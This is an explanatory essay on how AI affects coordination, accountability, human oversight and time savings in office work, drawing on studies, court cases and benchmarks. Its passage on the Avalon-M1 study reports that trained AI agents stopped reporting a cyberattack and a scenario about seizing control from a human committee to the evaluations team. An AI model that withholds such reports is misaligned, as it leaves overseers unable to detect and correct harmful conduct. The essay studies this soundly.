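The need to check results could also set a minimum amount of coordination work. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, argue that AI will make it cheap to connect specialised software. Connecting fifty programs directly to one another takes 1,225 links, but only fifty if they all use one shared standard. A person or program must still check that the combined result is right. The amount of checking grows with the number of tasks, and can grow faster if each task involves more programs whose errors affect one another.

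### AI agents that developed a hierarchy

Researchers can't easily tell from human organisations how much coordination the work itself requires, because managers may add layers for the sake of their own rank, as Parkinson thought. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations made up only of AI agents, which have no salaries or careers to protect. One agent acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists. All were copies of the same language model and differed only in their instructions and what they had seen. They shared files and a message board, and each could read the complete working record of any other.

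The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to a high score more likely. Every agent in a team received the same score, whatever it had contributed, and a time limit rewarded teams for working in parallel.

Early in training, the specialists typically all reported to the chief executive. As training went on, agents with lead roles, such as "Lead Engineer", rose from about 1% of hires to 11% in tasks that involved building software from scratch, and from about 2% to 8.2% on a separate set of test tasks. The share of runs in which an agent reviewed a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. Some reviews were valuable, as when one agent recalculated 30 cases and found that a colleague's optical design failed every optical requirement. Others were wrong, as when a reviewer in a chemistry task mistook a ring of four carbon atoms for a ring of three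 and the agent whose work was under review had to fix the error.

The lead agents mostly built things, and only 6.5% of their actions went to coordination, against 31% for the other specialists. Those specialists read the lead's working record 15 times as often as they read one another's. The chief executive also relied on that record instead of inspecting everyone's work. The leads look more like Dorsey and Botha's player-coaches than like managers who collect status reports, and the shared records carried much of the information, as one would expect from their essay.

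Even so, coordination took up a lot of time. Zarov and colleagues counted hiring, messages, reading colleagues' records and using the shared archive, but not time spent waiting. Coordination took 12% of working time in teams allowed one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. The tree formula fits these results well if each channel takes 16.2% of an agent's time, about eight times the figure in the earlier example. For nine agents, the formula then gives about 29%, close to the 30% measured. If each channel took the same share of time, nine agents that all talked to one another would need 130% of their working time for coordination.

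The result depends partly on what counts as coordination. If using the shared archive doesn't count, the average agent's share falls from 21% to 12.5%, and the tree formula fits less well.

Teams scored below average if they hardly coordinated or if they spent more than 40% of their time on it. Among teams allowed five to eight specialists, those that spent 15 to 20% of their time coordinating scored best. Teams allowed eight specialists averaged 30%. They may have been coordinating too much, or harder tasks may have both required more coordination and lowered scores. The differences in scores were small.

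These results support the view that coordination has a function even where nobody is seeking status. They don't prove it, because Zarov and colleagues built the chief executive's role into the system, and the model had learned from human writing, where lead engineers are common. Giving every agent the same score can also reinforce a habit that accompanies success without causing it. The researchers did not report a removal test, which would have forbidden lead roles and compared the scores.

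In a test by the AI company Anthropic, a hundred AI agents had only messaging tools and no imposed structure. When they worked on formal mathematics, they formed two tiers, with about a dozen sub-leaders. Agents running the same model formed no hierarchy on a task about a knowledge base. This suggests that the hierarchy depended on the work, though the model had also learned from human writing and may have picked up this way of organizing from it.

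Dividing the work improved speed more than quality. Teams of up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16, but they did not help on the coding benchmarks. A single agent that could produce as much text as a whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain, but took roughly three times as long.

In the experiment, the agents hired, briefed and corrected one another without a human manager, so nothing in it suggests that people have to do the coordinating. It doesn't show whether AI agents could also coordinate people. Unlike these agents, employees don't leave a complete record of their work for colleagues to read, and they don't all share equally in the result.

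The agents also became less likely to report problems to outsiders. In a simulation where other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, they refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which any of them reported the attack to the evaluations team fell from 77% to zero. Reporting fell almost as far in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. It also fell in a scenario about a falsified safety report, but then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect reporting fell because the training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the team, but they did not test that explanation.

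## Why do some tasks exist so that someone can be held responsible?

While coordination mainly helps people inside an organisation, accountability mostly serves people who can't watch the work as it happens, such as an investor, a patient or a judge. They want to know whom they can question, sue or dismiss if the work is wrong. In most years nothing goes wrong and nobody needs to know who was responsible, so tasks that make someone accountable are easy to mistake for waste.

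### Five documents that somebody answers for

A bank that lends to a company can't inspect the company's ledgers, so it relies on an auditor's signature. If the accounts prove false and the audit was careless, the auditor risks a lawsuit, a fine and the loss of a licence. An AI system could draft the same opinion, and might examine every transaction, while a human team would sample a few hundred. If nobody at the audit firm reads the draft, the bank can still sue the firm, but it no longer knows that someone whose career was at risk looked at the accounts.

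Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of companies listed in the United States have had to certify that they have reviewed the accounts and know of no material falsehood in them. Congress introduced the rule after the collapse of Enron, whose former chief executive had told legislators that he didn't know the accounts were misleading. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report risks up to 20 years in prison. Anyone could copy out the certificate's standard wording, but it is valuable to shareholders because it takes away the signer's excuse of not knowing. Software that attached a stored signature to an unread report would restore that excuse. Even a real signature doesn't guarantee a conviction. A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the rule, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

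A doctor's note is different because colleagues use it every day. The doctor on the night shift reads it to find out why a patient isn't getting penicillin. If the note is wrong and the patient suffers, the doctor who signed it may face a negligence claim or a disciplinary hearing. AI systems now draft such notes from recordings of consultations. An unread draft that leaves out an allergy is dangerous no matter who signs it, but an accurate one gives the night shift most of what it needs. Much of a note's purpose is therefore to coordinate care, which a machine can take over more easily than liability.

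A bank's compliance file on a customer might record where the customer's money came from and why an employee found the explanation credible. Hardly anyone reads these files. A regulator may sample a few, and investigators read the rest after a scandal, when the compliance officer risks a fine or a ban from the industry. If an AI system fills in the file and nobody reads it, the bank has a record of a judgement that no employee made. That record could count against the bank if it contains a warning that everyone missed.

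Board minutes protect individual directors as well as informing shareholders. In many American states, the law presumes that a director who attended a meeting agreed with its decisions unless the minutes record a dissent or the director objects in writing. A director who opposed a disastrous merger may need that record years later. AI transcription can record a meeting more fully than a secretary, but directors can still dispute what they decided if the board never reads and approves the transcript.

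### Garicano's argument for human authority

Luis Garicano, whose theory of knowledge hierarchies explains managers by what they know, has added an explanation based on authority. He sets it out in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, a 2026 essay that draws on his work with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. The argument runs as follows:

1. Contracts leave many matters open. A building contract may set a deadline in March without providing for the day when the electrician and the plumber both need the same wall.
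2. Somebody must have the authority to settle what the contract leaves open. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called this authority residual decision rights.
3. Whoever decides must bear the consequences, which means that other people can sue, dismiss or publicly blame them. Garicano's example is the speaker maker Sonos, which replaced its chief executive after a failed product launch and moved on.
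4. The people who lose by a decision must accept it as legitimate. They are more likely to do so if the process looked fair and the person who decided is answerable for the result.
5. Nobody can sue or dismiss an AI system, and it has no reputation to lose. A human therefore has to hold the residual decision rights, at least until the law creates equivalents of professional licences and company registries for AI.

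Garicano adds that whoever makes the decision needs knowledge that people withhold because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position. A plumber who could wait until Thursday may not admit it to a scheduling program or to the site manager.

The argument is strongest on incomplete contracts and weakest on the need for an individual to bear the blame. A company is a legal person, so a customer can sue it whether a manager or a machine made the decision. Garicano also doesn't separate two purposes of dismissal. The threat of dismissal gives managers a reason to take care, which an AI system might not need if it decided well without it. Dismissing a manager also shows outsiders that the company has changed course, which replacing software may not do as convincingly.

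His claim about legitimacy is plausible, but he overstates it when he writes that meetings "are not information exchanges" but rituals of procedural fairness. Workers in Microsoft's 2023 survey most often valued meetings for the information they got.

A commenter on Silicon Continent objects that licences, registries and the standing to be sued are products of policy, and that governments are already adapting some of them to AI. Garicano accepts that AI could acquire such standing in principle, so the two mostly disagree about how soon. Legislatures have already made companies legal persons. But a court can seize a company's assets and question its directors, and suing an AI system that had neither would achieve little.

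The argument holds even if the human doesn't make most of the decisions. A site manager could let an AI system settle 99 of every 100 disputes over access and still be the person the plumber complains to.

### Who answered when AI got it wrong?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The policy on another page of the website didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the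 chatbot told customers. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission".

The case counts against the strongest reading of Garicano's argument. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, yet Moffatt could still recover the money from the company. Moffatt lacked someone with the authority to correct the mistake without a lawsuit. An Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the tribunal did not rule until a year later.

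Deloitte was also held responsible as a firm. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired it to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. According to Fortune (2025), the published report contained references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media. The department then wrote to Deloitte demanding a response and assurance by the close of business that day. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than 97,000 Australian dollars, or 22%, of a contract worth about 440,000. The department said the substance of the review still stood.

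The refund shows what a client gains by having a firm to hold responsible, but it also shows how little the firm may check its work. Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught the invented sources before publication. Similar problems have since appeared in other consultancy reports. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after several organisations said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue. A month later, The Irish Times ran *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). A "hallucination" is false content that an AI system produces as if it were true.

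The problem extends beyond consultancies. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) covers a survey in which more than six in ten financial services professionals believed an AI error had reached work for clients. The survey measured their suspicions, not the number of errors.

Courts punish individuals more readily because a lawyer signs each filing. The Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, stated the principle most clearly in its order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). A California immigration firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write its legal arguments. One brief cited two cases that did not exist, and the lawyer who signed it had not read the cases. The government's lawyers did not mention the fake cases in their reply. A second lawyer at the firm noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing, but both men blamed typing errors. The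 second lawyer also told the judges three times that nobody had used AI.

The judges held that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", and did not punish these lawyers for using AI. A lawyer who signs a document, they held, attests that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its accuracy. The judges ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500 and barred them from practising before the court for six months, mainly because of the false explanations. The firm told the court that it had hired a licensed lawyer to read every future brief. In this case the threat of punishment did create useful work, because no licensed lawyer had been checking the citations before.

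Five days after that order, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed citations invented by AI, according to the law firm Steptoe. Courts don't always assign responsibility strictly by signature. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a court sanctioned a lawyer partly for failing to supervise a colleague who had signed the filing. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but spared the local one, who had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

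Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would bring the highest sentence and make the judge weep. Court of Appeal judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, and the police removed the officer from frontline duty. A victim statement has value only as the victim's own account, so a machine-written one would fail even if every sentence were accurate.

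Invented citations may be a passing problem. Damien Charlotin, a researcher interviewed in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), had found 2,334 court cases worldwide with hallucinated material by November 2026. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though late additions could still raise the most recent figures. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models. The Ninth Circuit's judges worry more about subtler errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice the error.

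### What the law requires of human overseers

Europe has the most explicit duties, but the main ones don't apply yet. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to certain important decisions made solely by automated means. It allows exceptions, but under the main ones people can still ask for a human to intervene. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a researcher who suggests that organisations take cues from this rule when planning AI oversight.

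The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 14 doesn't require a person to check each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. In those cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the rule has exemptions for police and border authorities.

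These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

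American courts have mostly relied on the older duty that comes with signing a filing. The Ninth Circuit's rules don't regulate how anyone prepares a filing, whether by hand, through a subordinate or with AI. Some courts require more. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

### When checking becomes a ritual

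Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the classic criticism of such arrangements in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Inspectors often couldn't judge the surgery or the teaching directly, so they examined whether the organisation had a system for checking itself. Staff then worked to produce records that inspectors could check. When an audit missed a scandal, the usual response was more auditing. Power concluded that much checking had become a ritual that reassured people, whether or not it improved the work.

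His criticism resembles Meyer and Rowan's account of procedures that organisations keep for legitimacy, but it is more damaging to the case for hidden functions. Someone defending a form that looks pointless can nearly always say that it provides accountability. Deloitte's Australian review was commissioned to give independent assurance about an automated system, but it passed through two large organisations before an outsider found the invented sources.

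Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, suggests that sincere reviewers fail too. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid.

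Experts do better, but still not well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
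| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody's health depended on these ratings, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would in a clinic. Still, an expert who approves an AI system's work may not have caught most of its mistakes. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness alone may not reduce it much.

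Accountability seems to help. In a follow-up, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of this kind. The experiment supports a modest case for signatures, that they help when signers know what they are answering for and expect to be asked about it. In practice, that expectation may be weak. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Only 116 included a professional sanction, and the median payment, where there was one, was $3,000.

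Better AI could make human review less useful even as the results improve. Suppose a reviewer approves 200 files a day, 2% of them contain an error, and the reviewer catches half. Each day, two errors are caught and two get through. If a better system makes errors in only 0.1% of files, the reviewer will hardly ever see one and might catch only a tenth of them. Fewer than one error a week would then get through, but the reviewer would catch only one every fifty working days, or one per 10,000 files, which makes the review close to useless for finding mistakes. The reviewer's signature might still matter to a customer who needs someone to complain to, but the reviewer doesn't need to skim the files to serve that purpose.

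An organisation can test whether a check has become a formality by putting known errors into a sample of files and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. If the reviewer misses nearly all the errors, the organisation should change the check or stop paying for it, though it may still keep a named person in charge of the process.

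### How many people does responsibility require?

Even where someone does need to be held responsible, that may justify only a few of the jobs around it. Suppose a junior lawyer takes 30 hours to write a brief that cites 30 cases, and the senior lawyer who signs it spends 15 minutes reading each case, or 7.5 hours. If an AI system writes the brief instead, the firm needs only the senior lawyer's 7.5 hours, 80% less than the original 37.5. The client and the court can still hold the senior lawyer responsible.

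The legal standard determines how many such briefs one lawyer can sign. If signers must read everything they cite, as the Ninth Circuit requires, one lawyer can responsibly sign about five in a forty-hour week. If the law required only a name, one lawyer could sign thousands. A lawyer who signed that many would have much to lose but little chance of preventing the loss, and would mostly serve as someone to blame.

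Garicano cites projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that fit this pattern. The Bureau expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. These are forecasts, and liability can explain only part of the difference because most accountants never sign an audit. Garicano also acknowledges the damage to junior career ladders. Firms that stop hiring people to prepare the work may later struggle to find people who know enough to sign it.

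Insurance could take over another part of the signer's role. Doctors, lawyers and auditors already insure themselves against claims, and an insurer could compensate the victims of an AI system's mistakes whether or not a person had approved its output. If insurers charged more to cover systems with worse records, companies would also have a financial reason to choose reliable ones. But an insurer can't go to prison, lose a medical licence or explain to a court why a bank trusted a particular customer. It would probably also ask for evidence that a company monitors its AI systems, which could create more paperwork that few people read.

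New liability rules could work in a similar way by making companies pay for harm without proof that any individual was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does this for defective software by treating it as a product. It covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt recover an airfare or the Australian government get its money back from Deloitte.

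## How much of this work can AI do, and how much time does it save?

As of late 2026, AI systems can match a person's result for a large share of the documents, spreadsheets and slides that offices produce, if somebody has already worked out what is needed and collected the material. Matching a person's result is the first half of the automation test. Measured time savings are much smaller than that share suggests, but most of the measurements come from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were far weaker.

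### Tests built from real office work

OpenAI's test GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. The tasks come from professionals' own work and take an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals compare an AI model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that graders judged the work of that model, released in April 2026, to be at least as good as the expert's in 84.9% of comparisons.

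OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced the newer GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run 220 of the tasks on newer systems. In the resulting *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, on a scale that sets a cheaper model at 1600. By the usual formula for such ratings, Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The scale includes no human experts, so it can't be used to measure how far the best models have moved past them.

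A second test gives a much lower figure. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the test came out in late 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

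GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work probably explains more of the gap than the length of the projects, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 3D models, architecture, animation or audio, which require specialised software and a trained eye. GDPval is the closer guide to the work of an accountant or a policy officer.

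GDPval's tasks are also tidier than real office work. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* introduced a test in which models have to find much of what they need in nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict one another. The 91 tasks belong to four several-week projects in areas such as data science and corporate strategy. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

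Meeting every requirement is a strict standard. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks would pass all of them only 12% of the time, even though a colleague could correct most of its work quickly. But the models were well short of 90%. The stronger ones passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. They often missed requirements that appeared in the files but not in the request.

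The 3% is probably out of date, because newer models do better. Fable 5 no longer appears among the top fifteen entries in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first. The ranking doesn't include the share of tasks on which the new leaders meet every requirement.

The table shows the best published scores on these tests and two others. APEX-Agents uses tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and GDP.pdf tests reasoning over long professional documents.

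| Test | Tasks | How graders judge the work | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations | Professionals compare it with an expert's | 84.9% as good or better (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Three evaluators compare it with a freelancer's | 15.8% acceptable (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Against a list of criteria | 59.1% (Qwen4 Max, November 2026) |
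| GDP.pdf | Questions about 4,592 pages of documents | Against 1,275 criteria written by experts | 31% met every criterion (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks in four long projects | Against a list of criteria, and against other models | 3% met every criterion (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

Scores are rising quickly. The best model got 24% on APEX-Agents when the test came out, compared with the 59.1% in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, although the two versions of the test may differ slightly. Progress also seems broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that performance mostly improved gradually across many kinds of work at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps confined to a narrow group of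 tasks.

Scoring rules can change a benchmark result as much as a new model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows such as updating customer records across several programs. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 69% for the same model on its own version of the test, which gives credit for each objective the model completes. A firm that wants a workflow to run without supervision needs to know how often the model gets every step right, which a partial-credit score doesn't measure.

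### What the tests leave out

In all of these tests, someone has already decided that the task is worth doing and who should receive the result. Given last year's spreadsheet and the new salary figures, a model might produce a flawless budget for next year. But a finance officer preparing that budget at work may discover that two departments are both counting on the same 50,000 euros. Someone then has to persuade one of them to give way, and the quality of the spreadsheet makes little difference to whether they agree.

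Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for the research group Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. For the Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs excluded projects that require direct contact with a client. This makes the test easier to run and its results easier to compare, but it removes one of the main ways people find out what a client wants.

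AI systems can find out some of this. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the result, and continues with other parts of the task while it waits. But none of these tests measures whether colleagues would be as candid with a model as with a person, or whether two people who disagree would accept the model's proposal.

### What people use AI for

Nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or code, within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That figure includes people who use it only at home. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by the job task they resemble. In the January 2026 edition, computer and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up about a third of conversations in the Claude app and nearly half of the use by businesses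 that connect Claude to their own software.

Programmers make up a far smaller share of the workforce than that, so Claude's users were not typical office workers. Microsoft's Copilot is closer to ordinary office use, and nearly half of the Copilot conversations Microsoft sampled in February 2026 supported analysis and similar thinking. These counts don't show how much time people saved, though, because a conversation that replaces an afternoon of work counts the same as one that produces a summary the reader didn't need.

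### The Microsoft Copilot experiment

The largest experiment on time savings in ordinary offices ran from September 2023 to October 2024. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences for Copilot, which Microsoft had built into its email, meeting and document software. This was too few for everyone, so firms could distribute the licences by lottery. About half of the participants received one, and the firms kept those assignments for six months.

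The researchers measured time from software records, so their results didn't depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm. The records showed how long people spent on email or in meetings, but not what anyone wrote. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the lottery and the automatic records left them less room to favour it than a customer survey would have.

More than 90% of the workers with a licence tried Copilot, but the average worker used it in only 41% of the weeks. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use to 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their earlier email, meeting and document habits did. Dillon and colleagues suspect this is because of differences in training or management, which they couldn't measure.

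*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, covered more than 6,000 workers at 56 of the firms. It reported time spent reading emails, while the later analysis counted all time spent in Outlook, the email program. The table combines results from both analyses.

| Weekly time on | Average without Copilot | Effect of access | Effect of use |
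|---|---|---|---|
| Reading emails (earlier analysis) | 2.8 hours | 12 minutes less | 31 minutes less |
| Email in Outlook (later analysis) | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Teams meetings (later analysis) | 5.2 hours | 5 minutes more | 11 minutes more |
| Work in Word (later analysis) | 1.6 hours | 7 minutes more | 14 minutes more |

The email savings are statistically solid. The small increases for meetings and Word could easily be chance.

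The effect of access is the difference between everyone who won a licence, including those who ignored Copilot, and everyone who did not. The effect of use is an estimate for people who used Copilot regularly because they had won a licence. Regular use meant at least once a week in the earlier analysis and in at least half of the weeks in the later one.

To estimate how much time regular users saved, the researchers divided the effect of winning a licence by the increase in regular use that the lottery caused. Comparing users with non-users could have been misleading, because the keenest users might already have had unusual jobs or habits. In the later analysis, winning a licence cut email time by an average of 1.29 hours and, judging from the published figures, raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. If those extra regular users account for the whole saving, they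 saved an average of 1.29 ÷ 0.36, or about 3.6 hours each.

That assumption probably makes the effect of use look too large, since people who used Copilot only occasionally may also have saved some time. For a firm deciding whether to buy 100 licences, the effect of access is the better guide. It suggests a saving of about 129 hours a week, whereas multiplying the 3.6-hour effect of use by 100 would give 360.

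The email savings also depend on what counts as email time. In the later analysis, an email session ends once the worker goes 15 minutes without opening another message. Someone who opened one email every ten minutes from nine until noon, and read each for a minute, would count as spending about three hours on email. If Copilot led that person to read them all together at nine, the recorded time would fall to about 20 minutes, although the time spent reading would be the same.

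Some of the 3.6 hours is probably of this kind, because regular users fit their email into fewer sessions. They also gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes, which may be valuable in itself. The half hour saved on reading, 18% of the total, is a firmer figure, but it leaves out any time saved on writing replies.

Workers replied to about as many conversations as before, so these savings didn't come from neglecting their colleagues. In the later analysis, regular users also spent about 50 minutes less each week on email outside working hours.

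The results for documents are less clear. In the earlier analysis, people who used Copilot finished the Word documents they led 12% sooner. The later one found a clear improvement only for documents with several authors, which regular users finished about three days sooner. Both figures measure the time from starting a document to finishing it, and for most of that time nobody is working on it. Time spent in Word did not fall, so the experiment gives no evidence that drafting took fewer hours.

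Meeting time did not fall either, even though people used Copilot more often in meetings than anywhere else. It could transcribe and summarise discussions and answer questions about what someone had missed. Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations. Better records may have made meetings more useful, so people moved other work into them. Or people may have needed their colleagues' consent to shorten or cancel a meeting, whereas they could change how they handled their own inbox without it. The researchers favour the second, because the types of meetings people attended hardly changed.

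If so, meetings might get shorter once everyone in them has an AI assistant. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Participants with more such colleagues did not reduce their meeting time, but this is a weak test because even in that group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had access.

### Two trials in the British government

Britain's Government Digital Service ran a larger but less rigorous trial. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, it gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. More than 70% also said Copilot cut the time they spent searching for information.

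These savings are people's own estimates. Someone may remember that Copilot drafted a letter in seconds and forget the ten minutes spent correcting it. Workers can also save time on a task and produce something worse, so an evaluator has to check the quality of the work as well as the time it took.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 Copilot licences between October and December 2024, using surveys, diaries, interviews and a few observed tasks. Most users were satisfied. In the observed tasks, they summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without Copilot, but saved very little time writing emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and less accurate, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well. The department found no clear evidence that the reported time savings had made it more productive.

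The evaluators collected little data on productivity, so their finding doesn't show that Copilot had no effect. The observed tasks also involved few people. Still, the Excel result contradicted the time savings workers recorded in their diaries, which is a good reason to treat the 26-minute figure with caution.

### Which kinds of work take less time?

The evidence that AI saves time is strongest for reading, where both the Microsoft experiment and the observed government tasks showed savings. Searching comes next, though that evidence is mostly self-reported. For drafting, the results depend on the setting. Controlled experiments have found large savings when people use AI for a single writing task, but the Copilot experiment found no drop in time spent in Word, and the government trial found that people made slides faster but at lower quality.

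Time spent in meetings did not fall, and nobody measured how long people took to make decisions. When people are slow to decide because they disagree, summarizing the figures faster is unlikely to save much time.

Workers in the Copilot experiment spent 2.8 hours a week reading emails, or 7% of a forty-hour week, so even perfect software for reading emails could save them no more than that. To save more, AI has to take over writing, analysis or whole tasks, or people have to change how they meet and make decisions.

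The trials of 2023 and 2024 can't show how much time AI saves now, because they tested much weaker tools that mostly summarised, searched and drafted when a worker asked. Current AI agents can work through a folder of files, use several programs and return a finished spreadsheet. Even a year after the Copilot experiment ended, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the 2024 figures are best read as a measure of early assistants, not as a limit on how much time AI can save.

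### How much time could an agent save on a whole task?

Published trials of AI agents in offices lag behind the technology. No randomised experiment as large as the Copilot study seems to have measured how many hours workers save by handing whole tasks to agents. The capability tests can't fill this gap alone, because they measure the quality of the result but not the time a person spends explaining the task and checking the work.

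A simple model combines the two. Suppose a task takes a person H hours, explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes s hours, and the agent's work is acceptable with probability p. If it isn't, the person starts again. The expected time with the agent is

s + (1 − p)H

The agent saves time on average only if s is less than pH. The table assumes that explaining and checking take one hour. The success rates come from three of the tests, and the seven hours for AA-Briefcase are an assumption. The last column also assumes that the person repairs a failed result in half the time the whole task would have taken.

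| Success rate | Task length | Expected time if failures mean starting again | Expected time if failures can be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.9% (GDPval) | 7 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 15.8% (Remote Labor Index) | 11.5 hours | 10.7 hours | 5.8 hours |
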